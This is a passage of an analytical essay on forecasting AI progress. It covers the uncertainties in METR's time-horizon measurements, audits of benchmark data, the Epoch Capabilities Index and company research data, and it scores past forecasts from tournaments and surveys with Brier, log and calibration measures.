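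The greater danger is in extending METR's graph to month-long projects. Its 228 tasks stop at about 30 hours, and the line may not stay straight after that. Anyone who extends it has to guess how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer. If month-long tasks are hardly more difficult than week-long ones, a small gain in ability will extend the horizon from weeks to months. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere along the way, horizons could stall while AI keeps improving.

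### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

METR's method treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, although that figure may come from two or three engineers or from an expert's guess. A pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), carried this uncertainty through to the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis with code written mostly by AI. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the confidence intervals on the horizons themselves widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between engineers would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

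Leaving out failed attempts can also make the estimate of a task's human time too low. In the example of the four engineers, the one who gave up might have needed ten hours. Counting that attempt would raise the task's human time from two hours to three, and an AI system that did the task would get credit for a three-hour task. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

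An error that scales every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If every horizon *h* should be *k* times as long, its logarithm becomes log₂(*k*) + log₂(*h*), so each point moves up by the same amount and the slope of the trend line doesn't change. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it moves the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by a little over four months, which hardly matters to a forecast for the 2030s.

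An error that grows with the length of the task would do more harm, because it would change the estimated doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have had stronger engineers on its harder tasks, which the public data can't confirm or rule out. Suppose recorded horizons rise from 1 hour to 16 in sixteen months, doubling every four months. If ordinary engineers would have needed twice as long for the hardest tasks, the true rise is from 1 hour to 32, and the doubling time is 3.2 months. METR also has the fewest measurements for long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR's announcement of the 228-task version, gives measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

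The choice of tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not vary, can also change the slope. When METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228, the horizon of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. Horizons fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131 for largely the same systems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) ranks the mix of tasks as a more important source of uncertainty than any statistical choice.

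METR's confidence intervals allow for this, which is one reason they are so wide. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Strong systems are even harder to measure, because a curve can locate the 50% point only if the system fails a fair number of tasks. In April 2026, the journalist Timothy B. Lee reported an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

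### Costa's audit of the public record

Forecasters often combine several measures, for instance by predicting time horizons from the amount of computation that developers will use in training. Fabricio Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to build a forecast of AI milestones in this way and decided that the public data couldn't support it. He published an audit of the data instead, covering 62 AI systems and 12 versions of benchmarks up to 12 August 2026. It asks five questions, which work for almost any forecast from data:

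1. Does the forecaster state which ability the forecast is about, and for which systems?
2. Do enough systems have measurements of both the predictor and the outcome?
3. When a benchmark changes, has anyone worked out how the new scores relate to the old?
4. Does the record include how testers ran each system and what resources they allowed it?
5. Does the stated uncertainty reflect where the data come from, whether anyone has replicated them and how far the sources depend on one another?

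Of the 62 systems, 43 had an estimate of training computation and 26 had a time horizon, but only seven had both. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, had computation estimates, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no computation estimate, including every one from 2026. A forecaster who draws a line from computation to time horizons is therefore relying on seven older systems whose developers disclosed enough for an estimate, and can't assume that the other systems are missing at random. METR may also skip some releases for lack of capacity, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

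For the third question, Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both the 170-task and the 228-task version. He fitted a line to the logarithms of the horizons and got a slope of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of 1 would mean that every horizon had changed by the same factor. With the slope Costa found, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a factor of 2^1.206, or about 2.3, on the new one. In METR's own figures, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 34 times that of the late-2023 GPT-4 on the old version and 89 times on the new one. Someone who combined old scores for early systems with new scores for recent ones would therefore see extra growth that came only from the change of version.

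Seven systems are too few to estimate the size of this effect precisely. The lower end of the interval is barely above 1, and Costa calculates that a comparison this small can reliably detect only departures of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take about 31 systems. Still, METR reached a similar view from the tasks themselves, judging that the new ones probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

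METR's change of testing software is an example of what the fourth question can uncover. On identical tasks, switching from the old software to the new raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered GPT-4o's from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. These differences lie within the confidence intervals, but METR found that GPT-4o and another model, o3, scored better with the old software by more than chance would explain.

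Costa counted 71 quantitative results in his record and found that 52 of them, or 73.2%, came from METR's time-horizon programme. By a standard measure of concentration, the record was equivalent to having fewer than two equally important sources. Because those 52 results share tasks, timings and a formula, they can all be wrong in the same direction and don't count as 52 separate confirmations. The percentage depends on which systems and results Costa chose to include, and he calls his record a sample rather than a census. He doesn't blame METR, whose careful documentation made much of the audit possible. A second organisation with its own long-running measurements would remedy this reliance on one source.

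### METR's November 2026 update

By mid-2026 the best systems could do most of the 228 tasks, and METR stopped adding points to the old graph after Claude Mythos in May. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the replacement on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). They added tasks that take people much longer and more open-ended ones, and chose work that matters for automating AI research.

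On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour for the best models in March 2025. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

Measuring a 27-hour horizon requires tasks that take people days, and timing people on those tasks is expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and probably cost more than a million dollars. As horizons get longer, measuring them will probably depend more on estimates of how long tasks take people.

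The models did less well at tasks that need judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, which its researchers then graded, and staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work, though. The best models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". That grade seems inconsistent with staff finding none of the designs useful, unless a design can meet METR's bar without being useful.

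Two grades a year apart are too few to establish a trend, and Matt Putz, a researcher at METR, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. Such tasks need human graders, who are slow and may disagree, and the results are coarse grades rather than measurements in hours.

Results on checkable tasks may also overstate AI's broader abilities because of how companies train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a computer can check the answer, so companies can most easily train models for the same kind of task that METR can most easily score. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives the same caveat, since the three metrics on which it found faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Forecasters can therefore rely fairly heavily on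 the 27 hours to predict when AI will automate coding. To predict when AI will run a research programme, they also need evidence about its ability to choose what to work on, and the update has only the coarse grades for that.

### Ranks and amounts

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that even with perfect tasks and exact timings, the graph would lack a proper vertical axis. Claims that AI is improving exponentially, or that a new model was a big leap, require an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis thinks that benchmark scores do little more than rank models, without showing how much better one is than another. He points out that if a benchmark tested whether AI could make scientific breakthroughs, any success would be transformative and a higher success rate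 would only be a bonus.

If four successive systems have horizons of one, two, four and eight hours, their progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. Measured in hours, it accelerates, with gains of one, two and four. On a benchmark whose longest task takes three hours, it would seem to be coming to a stop. Costa's audit has a real example, from six systems tested on both MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope linking the two tests ranged from 0.98 to 1.98, depending on how he transformed the scores.

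Many forecasts don't need an interval scale, however. The date on which an AI system first reaches a 40-hour horizon is the same whether one plots hours or their logarithms. Forecasters prefer the logarithmic scale because past results lie close to a straight line on it, and that regularity can help with prediction even if nobody can say that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of ability. Lewis's argument therefore defeats statements such as "AI became twice as capable this year" and any claim of acceleration that holds on only one scale. It doesn't affect forecasts of threshold dates, but forecasters have to justify extending the straight line by its past record, because the scale gives no independent reason to expect the line to continue.

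### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's main measure of progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks instead of relying on one set of tasks. Like Nguyen and Fithian's model, it comes from item-response theory. It gives each AI system an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness *s*, and treats the expected score as

score = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

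A system whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the known scores together.

This makes it possible to compare systems that never took the same test. Suppose *s* is 1 throughout. On an easy benchmark, an old system scores 50% and a middle one scores 88%, which puts the middle one 2 units ahead. On a hard benchmark, the middle system scores 12% and a new one scores 50%, so the new one is 2 units ahead of the middle one. The new system is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, although they have no benchmark in common. Only the middle system links the two benchmarks, so the comparison depends on its scores and on the assumption that both benchmarks measure the same ability.

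The index can stay useful for longer than any single benchmark, because harder benchmarks can be added before systems reach top marks on the old ones. It also uses tests from many makers, which partly addresses Costa's complaint about concentration. But Nguyen and Fithian note that its units mean nothing outside the index. Nobody can tell from a five-point gain what a system can do that it couldn't do before.

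People therefore convert index points back into hours. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Benjamin Todd used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best available models could do 30- to 40-hour tasks. The conversion carries over the errors of both measures. It also assumes that the relation between them will continue above the longest horizons anyone has measured, where forecasters most want to use it.

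In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) compared the index with Epoch AI's own office work by giving six models real tasks from the institute. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the broadest criticism of time horizons, arguing that METR's tasks are too unlike real jobs to be much evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He can cite METR's original paper, which lists ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores the tasks, so they can't depend much on taste or judgment. They don't involve coordinating with other people or AI systems. Few require using a limited resource sparingly, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Witkin adds that METR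 timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

The complaint about the people is easier to answer, since ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that odd timings would distort the time horizons much more than their doubling time. Witkin is partly right about realism. Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks, so the measure is somewhat informative within software. But they also cite work by Mertens and colleagues in which human time predicted AI success poorly across a wide range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for "all office work" may therefore mean very little. Witkin's conclusion that we learn almost nothing from the benchmark still goes too far, because AI has also been improving quickly at real work inside an AI company.

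The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI agents. From March to October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam thinks the company data refute the famous charts. He calculates that the 80% horizon, the length of task at which AI succeeds 80% of the time, is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predicted.

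Some of this gap was expected because, as Naam acknowledges, METR measures how long tasks take programmers with general skills, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. A job that OpenAI's staff would count as one hour might therefore be a ten-hour task by METR's measure.

The 80% threshold accounts for more of the slow growth Naam found. METR's formula can be applied roughly to OpenAI's four success rates if each range of task lengths is treated as a single length near its middle, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In March, the odds of success halved with each doubling of task length, much as in the invented example. By October, they fell by only a little over a third per doubling. The 50% horizon therefore rose from about 51 minutes to 133, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. The agents had become much better at long tasks but not much more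 reliable at short ones. These estimates are crude, since each curve has only two points and the 80% horizons are far below two hours, where the data begin. But they reproduce Naam's 16 minutes and slow growth, and they show rapid progress in the 50% horizon over the same period.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of work may explain why task length has come to matter less. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. An agent whose success varies this much by type of work will fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones.

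Naam still has a substantial case. METR's 27 hours is about twelve times the 133 minutes from OpenAI's data, slightly more than the tenfold difference that METR allowed for. On this rough estimate, horizons on real work at OpenAI were doubling about every five months, against 3.6 months for METR's tasks. At those rates, the gap would double about every thirteen months. But researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress, whereas METR gives every system the same tasks. OpenAI's figures also cover only one company and seven months.

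The forecast date depends heavily on which measure the forecaster starts from. For example, the target might be 50% success on tasks that need a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. Extrapolating from METR's 27 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months, puts the date around September 2027. Extrapolating from the 133 minutes in OpenAI's data, with a doubling every five months, puts it around May 2029.

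## Testing a forecast against outcomes

The five-month doubling time behind the May 2029 date comes from only two points, OpenAI's results for March and October 2026. A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the line will predict a third. Forecasters can test a method more strictly by holding back some past data and checking whether the method predicts it. An even stricter test is to publish predictions before the outcomes are known and compare them with what happens.

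### Fit, back-tests and registered forecasts

A good fit is stronger evidence when there are more data, but very different curves can still pass through the same points. Suppose a time horizon is 1 hour at the start, 2 hours after one year and 4 hours after two. The exponential 2^*t* and the quadratic 1 + *t*/2 + *t*²/2, with *t* in years, both pass through all three points. After three years the exponential gives 8 hours and the quadratic gives 7, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. After ten years they give 1,024 hours and 56 hours. A forecaster who tries enough curves can probably find one that fits the past data and predicts what they already expected.

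In a back-test, the forecaster picks a past date, applies the method using only the data available by then, and scores the forecast against what followed. For example, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Extending the average trend since 2019, a doubling every seven months, gives a horizon of about 7 hours by November 2026. Extending the faster trend since 2024, a doubling every four months, gives 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours, which is much closer to the faster trend's forecast, though they used different tasks.

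However, anyone who runs this back-test now already knows that the faster trend continued. In early 2025 nobody could be sure that it would, and Todd recalls that his own forecasts often fell halfway between the two trends. Although the method uses only the earlier data, the person who chose it has seen the later data too. Someone who back-tests ten methods and publishes the best has again fitted a curve to the past. It is fairer to fix a rule in advance, such as "use the doubling time of the last two years", apply it at many past dates and report every result.

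A back-test should also use the figures that people had at the time. METR changed its task set in 2026, which shortened the estimated doubling time. A back-test that used the revised figures to simulate a forecast made in 2025 would therefore rely on a steeper trend than any forecaster could have seen that year.

The problem is worse when the forecaster is a language model, because the answer may have been in its training data. Several papers have claimed, based on back-tests with questions that had already resolved, that language models forecast as well as superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, considers this evidence inconclusive because such tests are error-prone and many of the papers acknowledge that information leaked. It recommends live tournaments instead.

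In a live tournament, forecasters register their predictions before the event, so no information about the outcome can leak. The State of AI Report has registered predictions every year since 2018 and graded them publicly a year later, without changing the wording. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded so far. Few commentators do as much, but the authors grade themselves. They gave the ten predictions made in 2025 two full hits and five partial ones, so the success rate for that year is 20% if partial hits are excluded and 70% if they are included. The predictions also lack probabilities, so readers can't tell how good 33 hits out of 69 is. It would be impressive if the authors had thought each event 20% likely, and poor if they had thought each one 90% likely.

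Many of the missed predictions were right about the direction of events but wrong about the date. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. They accept that a prediction with a one-year deadline should count as a miss if events bear it out only later. Readers should be just as strict with AI timelines, because the date is the main part of the forecast.

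### Scoring a probability

Let *p* be the probability that a forecaster gave to an event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is

(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The log score uses only the probability *q* that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is *p* if the event happened and 1 − *p* if it didn't. One version, log loss, is −ln(*q*), and lower is again better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.69.

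Both are proper scoring rules. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance. If they say so, they should expect a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they say 100% instead, they should expect 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes the probability is *b* but states *p* should expect a score of *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*². The derivative with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *b*), so the expected score is lowest when the forecaster states their actual belief, *p* = *b*.

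Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper. If the score were the absolute difference between *p* and *o*, where lower is better, the same forecaster would expect to score 0.42 by reporting honestly and 0.30 by claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

The two scores differ most when an event happens that a forecaster thought very unlikely. Someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.980, and someone who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, which is hardly worse. Their log losses are 4.6 and 6.9, and someone who gave it 0% has an infinite loss. The log score is therefore better for rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% may decide how much a government spends on prevention. But a single overconfident answer can outweigh years of good ones in a forecaster's log score.

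A timeline gives a probability for every date, so it needs a score that covers them all. For each date *t*, let *o*(*t*) be 0 before AI reaches the target and 1 afterwards. The continuous ranked probability score adds up the Brier scores for every date:

∫ (*F*(*t*) − *o*(*t*))² d*t*

Forecasters lose points for placing probability too early or too late. Part of the score can be calculated before the target arrives, but it is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If AGI has not arrived by a certain date, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance by then has a Brier score of 0.01 for that date, and one who gave it a 1% chance has a score of 0.0001. The second score is better, but a reader who had trusted both forecasters equally should now favor the second by odds of only 1.1 to one.

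A score means little without something to compare it with. Metaculus analysed all the AI forecasts on its platform after a critic described its record on yes-or-no questions as near chance. The Brier score in question was 0.207, which is 17% lower than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But that baseline is easy to beat. If 30% of a set of questions resolve "yes", someone who knows only that and answers 30% every time will score 0.21. Metaculus says its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines, and that its forecasters did better on questions with a numerical answer.

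Small differences in score deserve suspicion. One of the papers in *AI forecasting in 2026* back-tested a language model on 177 Metaculus questions and reported a Brier score of 0.0934, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. The model's score included Platt scaling, a statistical correction that stretches or shrinks a forecaster's probabilities. Without the correction, the model scored 0.0999, which is worse than the crowd's score.

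### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. If the forecasts are ranges, about 80% of the 80% intervals should contain the true value.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, and is right about both frequencies, is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.09, because the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

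Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and the arrival of AGI will provide only one outcome. Even a hundred outcomes can be too few. If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance, usually between 61 and 79 of them will happen, so the count can't reliably show whether the events a forecaster rates at 70% really happen 70% of the time or 75%.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known test of AI forecasts against outcomes began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages over four months, with incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made others' forecasts more accurate. They made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release.

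The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the experts had given a 21.4% probability to the result that AI achieved, and the superforecasters had given it 9.3%. Since AI achieved the result, *o* = 1. The experts' Brier score is (0.214 − 1)² = 0.62 and the superforecasters' is (0.093 − 1)² = 0.82. Their log losses are −ln(0.214) = 1.54 and −ln(0.093) = 2.38. The experts did better on both scores, but a forecast of 50% would have scored better than either group's.

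The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities for two other benchmarks and for a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The Brier scores can be calculated from these probabilities and the outcomes.

| Outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
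|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The experts beat the superforecasters on all four questions, but it's hard to say how much this proves. They gave the MATH outcome 2.3 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and the ratios for the other three are 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. All four outcomes happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected, so a forecaster who missed that would get all four wrong. If the four questions really amount to one, the odds move only about three to one in the experts' favour. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would move the odds 65 to one. The right figure is somewhere between the two, probably nearer three to one.

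A single result that a forecaster gave a 21.4% probability does not by itself show that the forecast was bad. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see a benchmark score land in the top fifth of their own distribution one time in five.

Over all 38 questions, however, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Specialists may simply be optimistic about the technology they work on, which helps their scores when it advances quickly and hurts them when it doesn't. If so, the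 AI experts' better results don't show that they understood AI progress better.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which made the formulas hard to beat. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that the median beat the trend line. Anyone who claims skill at forecasting AI should therefore publish the score of a simple trend line next to their own.

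### The AI Digest survey of forecasts for 2025

In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes them as fairly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. Half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Value given at the time | Median forecast | Result |
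|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
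| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were roughly right, with some too high and others too low. They were much more accurate than the tournament's, but these forecasters were predicting one year ahead rather than nearly three. They had also volunteered for a survey about fast AI progress, and AI did progress fast that year.

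The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high afterwards, and these errors offset each other in the overall median.

Forecasters underestimated revenue partly because the survey gave them a starting figure that was too low. The $4.7 billion figure used an OpenAI number from August 2024, and by December the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have produced about $22 billion, so the old number accounts for roughly two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

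Forecasters also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. These medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, was void because OpenAI dropped the category.

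Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which allow a check on calibration. The intervals contained the true value 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. Over all seven questions the figure was 77%, close to the ideal 80%. But those 906 intervals concern only seven outcomes, and one more surprise like revenue would have lowered the figure noticeably. Respondents seem well calibrated on benchmarks but poorly calibrated on revenue, where they had less past data to go on.

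### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model and came third in the AI Digest survey, registered new forecasts on 14 January 2026. She predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over about 40.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explained how she had arrived at her forecast of a 24-hour horizon by December. The best model in January, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate they would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 because the recent trend might be faster.

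By 5 March, when she published that explanation, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months after its predecessor. The confidence interval was very wide, so she gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra, who had since joined METR, now guessed that the true horizon on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

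METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the forecast Cotra had given up and far below the one she replaced it with. But METR had changed the tasks in between, so the figure doesn't show which forecast was better. METR's previous change of tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. A shift of that size in either direction would turn 27 hours into 17 or 42, a range almost as wide as Cotra's interval. ErnestScribbler also examined possible errors in the human completion times, which add to the doubt.

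A rough calculation suggests that the new tasks give lower figures. If the horizon was 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, it should have reached about 68 hours by November. Working backwards from 27 hours in November gives less than 5 hours for February, just below the bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Either the 12-hour figure was far too high, or the same model would get a shorter horizon on the new tasks than on the old ones.

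The January forecast therefore looks good by the wording of the question, which asked what METR would report, though the question doesn't formally resolve until 31 December. It is still unclear whether Cotra was right in March that the forecast underestimated the underlying ability. This would be easier to judge if the question had specified which version of the task set counted.

Cotra also doubts that time horizons longer than a few weeks will be meaningful. A school test with a hundred questions is really a hundred 30-second tasks, and a software project of several months may similarly break up into jobs of a few weeks. If so, AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any length by dividing the work among themselves. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. If it did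 work, forecasts of when horizons will reach a year would no longer be useful.

### Whether short-run accuracy carries over to long-run questions

People use short-run scores mainly to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe, and the tournament's organisers had hoped to do the same. They compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, such as human extinction by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose risk estimates are most credible.

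This finding shows that the more accurate forecasters didn't agree with one another about the long run any more than the less accurate ones did, or at least didn't lean to one side. It can't show that skill fails to carry over to long-run questions, because nobody has measured anyone's accuracy on them.

The test was also too weak to rule out a moderate link. With 169 people, a correlation smaller than about 0.15 is hard to distinguish from zero. Scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, which weakens the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores came from real differences in skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as 0.15 and could easily be missed.

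The AI Digest survey had a similar result for timelines. Forecasters who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but by no more than chance would explain. This undermines the inference that, because the forecasters as a whole were about right on benchmarks, AI is about on track for their median date of 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* mentions this inference and calls it naive. The same reasoning would support later dates too, since the people who gave them were just as accurate.

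Forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, whose median forecast for AGI was at one point about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. A crucial disagreement between them is over how far benchmark scores represent progress towards AGI. If both expect the same scores next year, the actual scores will not be evidence for one forecast over the other.

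Accuracy on one question may not carry over to another question about the same date. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure well above that, at around $65 billion. Yet Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of real research tasks AI could do, by a factor of more than 100. A hundredfold error is only about seven doublings, or a little over two years of progress if each doubling takes four months. Still, a reader who trusted the scenario's task lengths because its revenue figures had proved too low would have been misled.

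Accuracy on short-run questions still seems likely to carry over somewhat to long-run questions that depend on the same assumption. Mathematics is the best example, because a long-run forecast there already looks decades too late. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. He says the two mistakes were connected. He hadn't expected such fast progress on FrontierMath, and he had also thought there might be a large gap between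 solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Anyone who noticed in late 2025 that AI was well ahead of his benchmark forecast had a reason to distrust his forecast for open problems.

General forecasting habits probably carry over from short-run to long-run forecasts as well. Todd found that he had underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise because he thought in percentage points, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected this. Someone who makes such a mistake when forecasting the next year will also make it when forecasting the next decade, where it will distort the result more. A bad short-run record is therefore stronger evidence against a long-run forecast than a good record is for it, because the long-run forecast also depends on things that one-year questions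 don't test, such as whether investment can keep growing or whether AI still needs a new idea.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-run proxies are hard to find. To test whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to longer ranges, organisers would need to ask the same people, on the same day, for forecasts one, five and ten years ahead on the same subject. They would need questions on which short and long AI timelines imply different answers, with enough separate causes behind the outcomes that one surprise couldn't decide the ranking. They would also have to say in advance how they will compare the scores, and include people who later drop out. They could then see whether the best forecasters at one year still beat a trend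 line at five.

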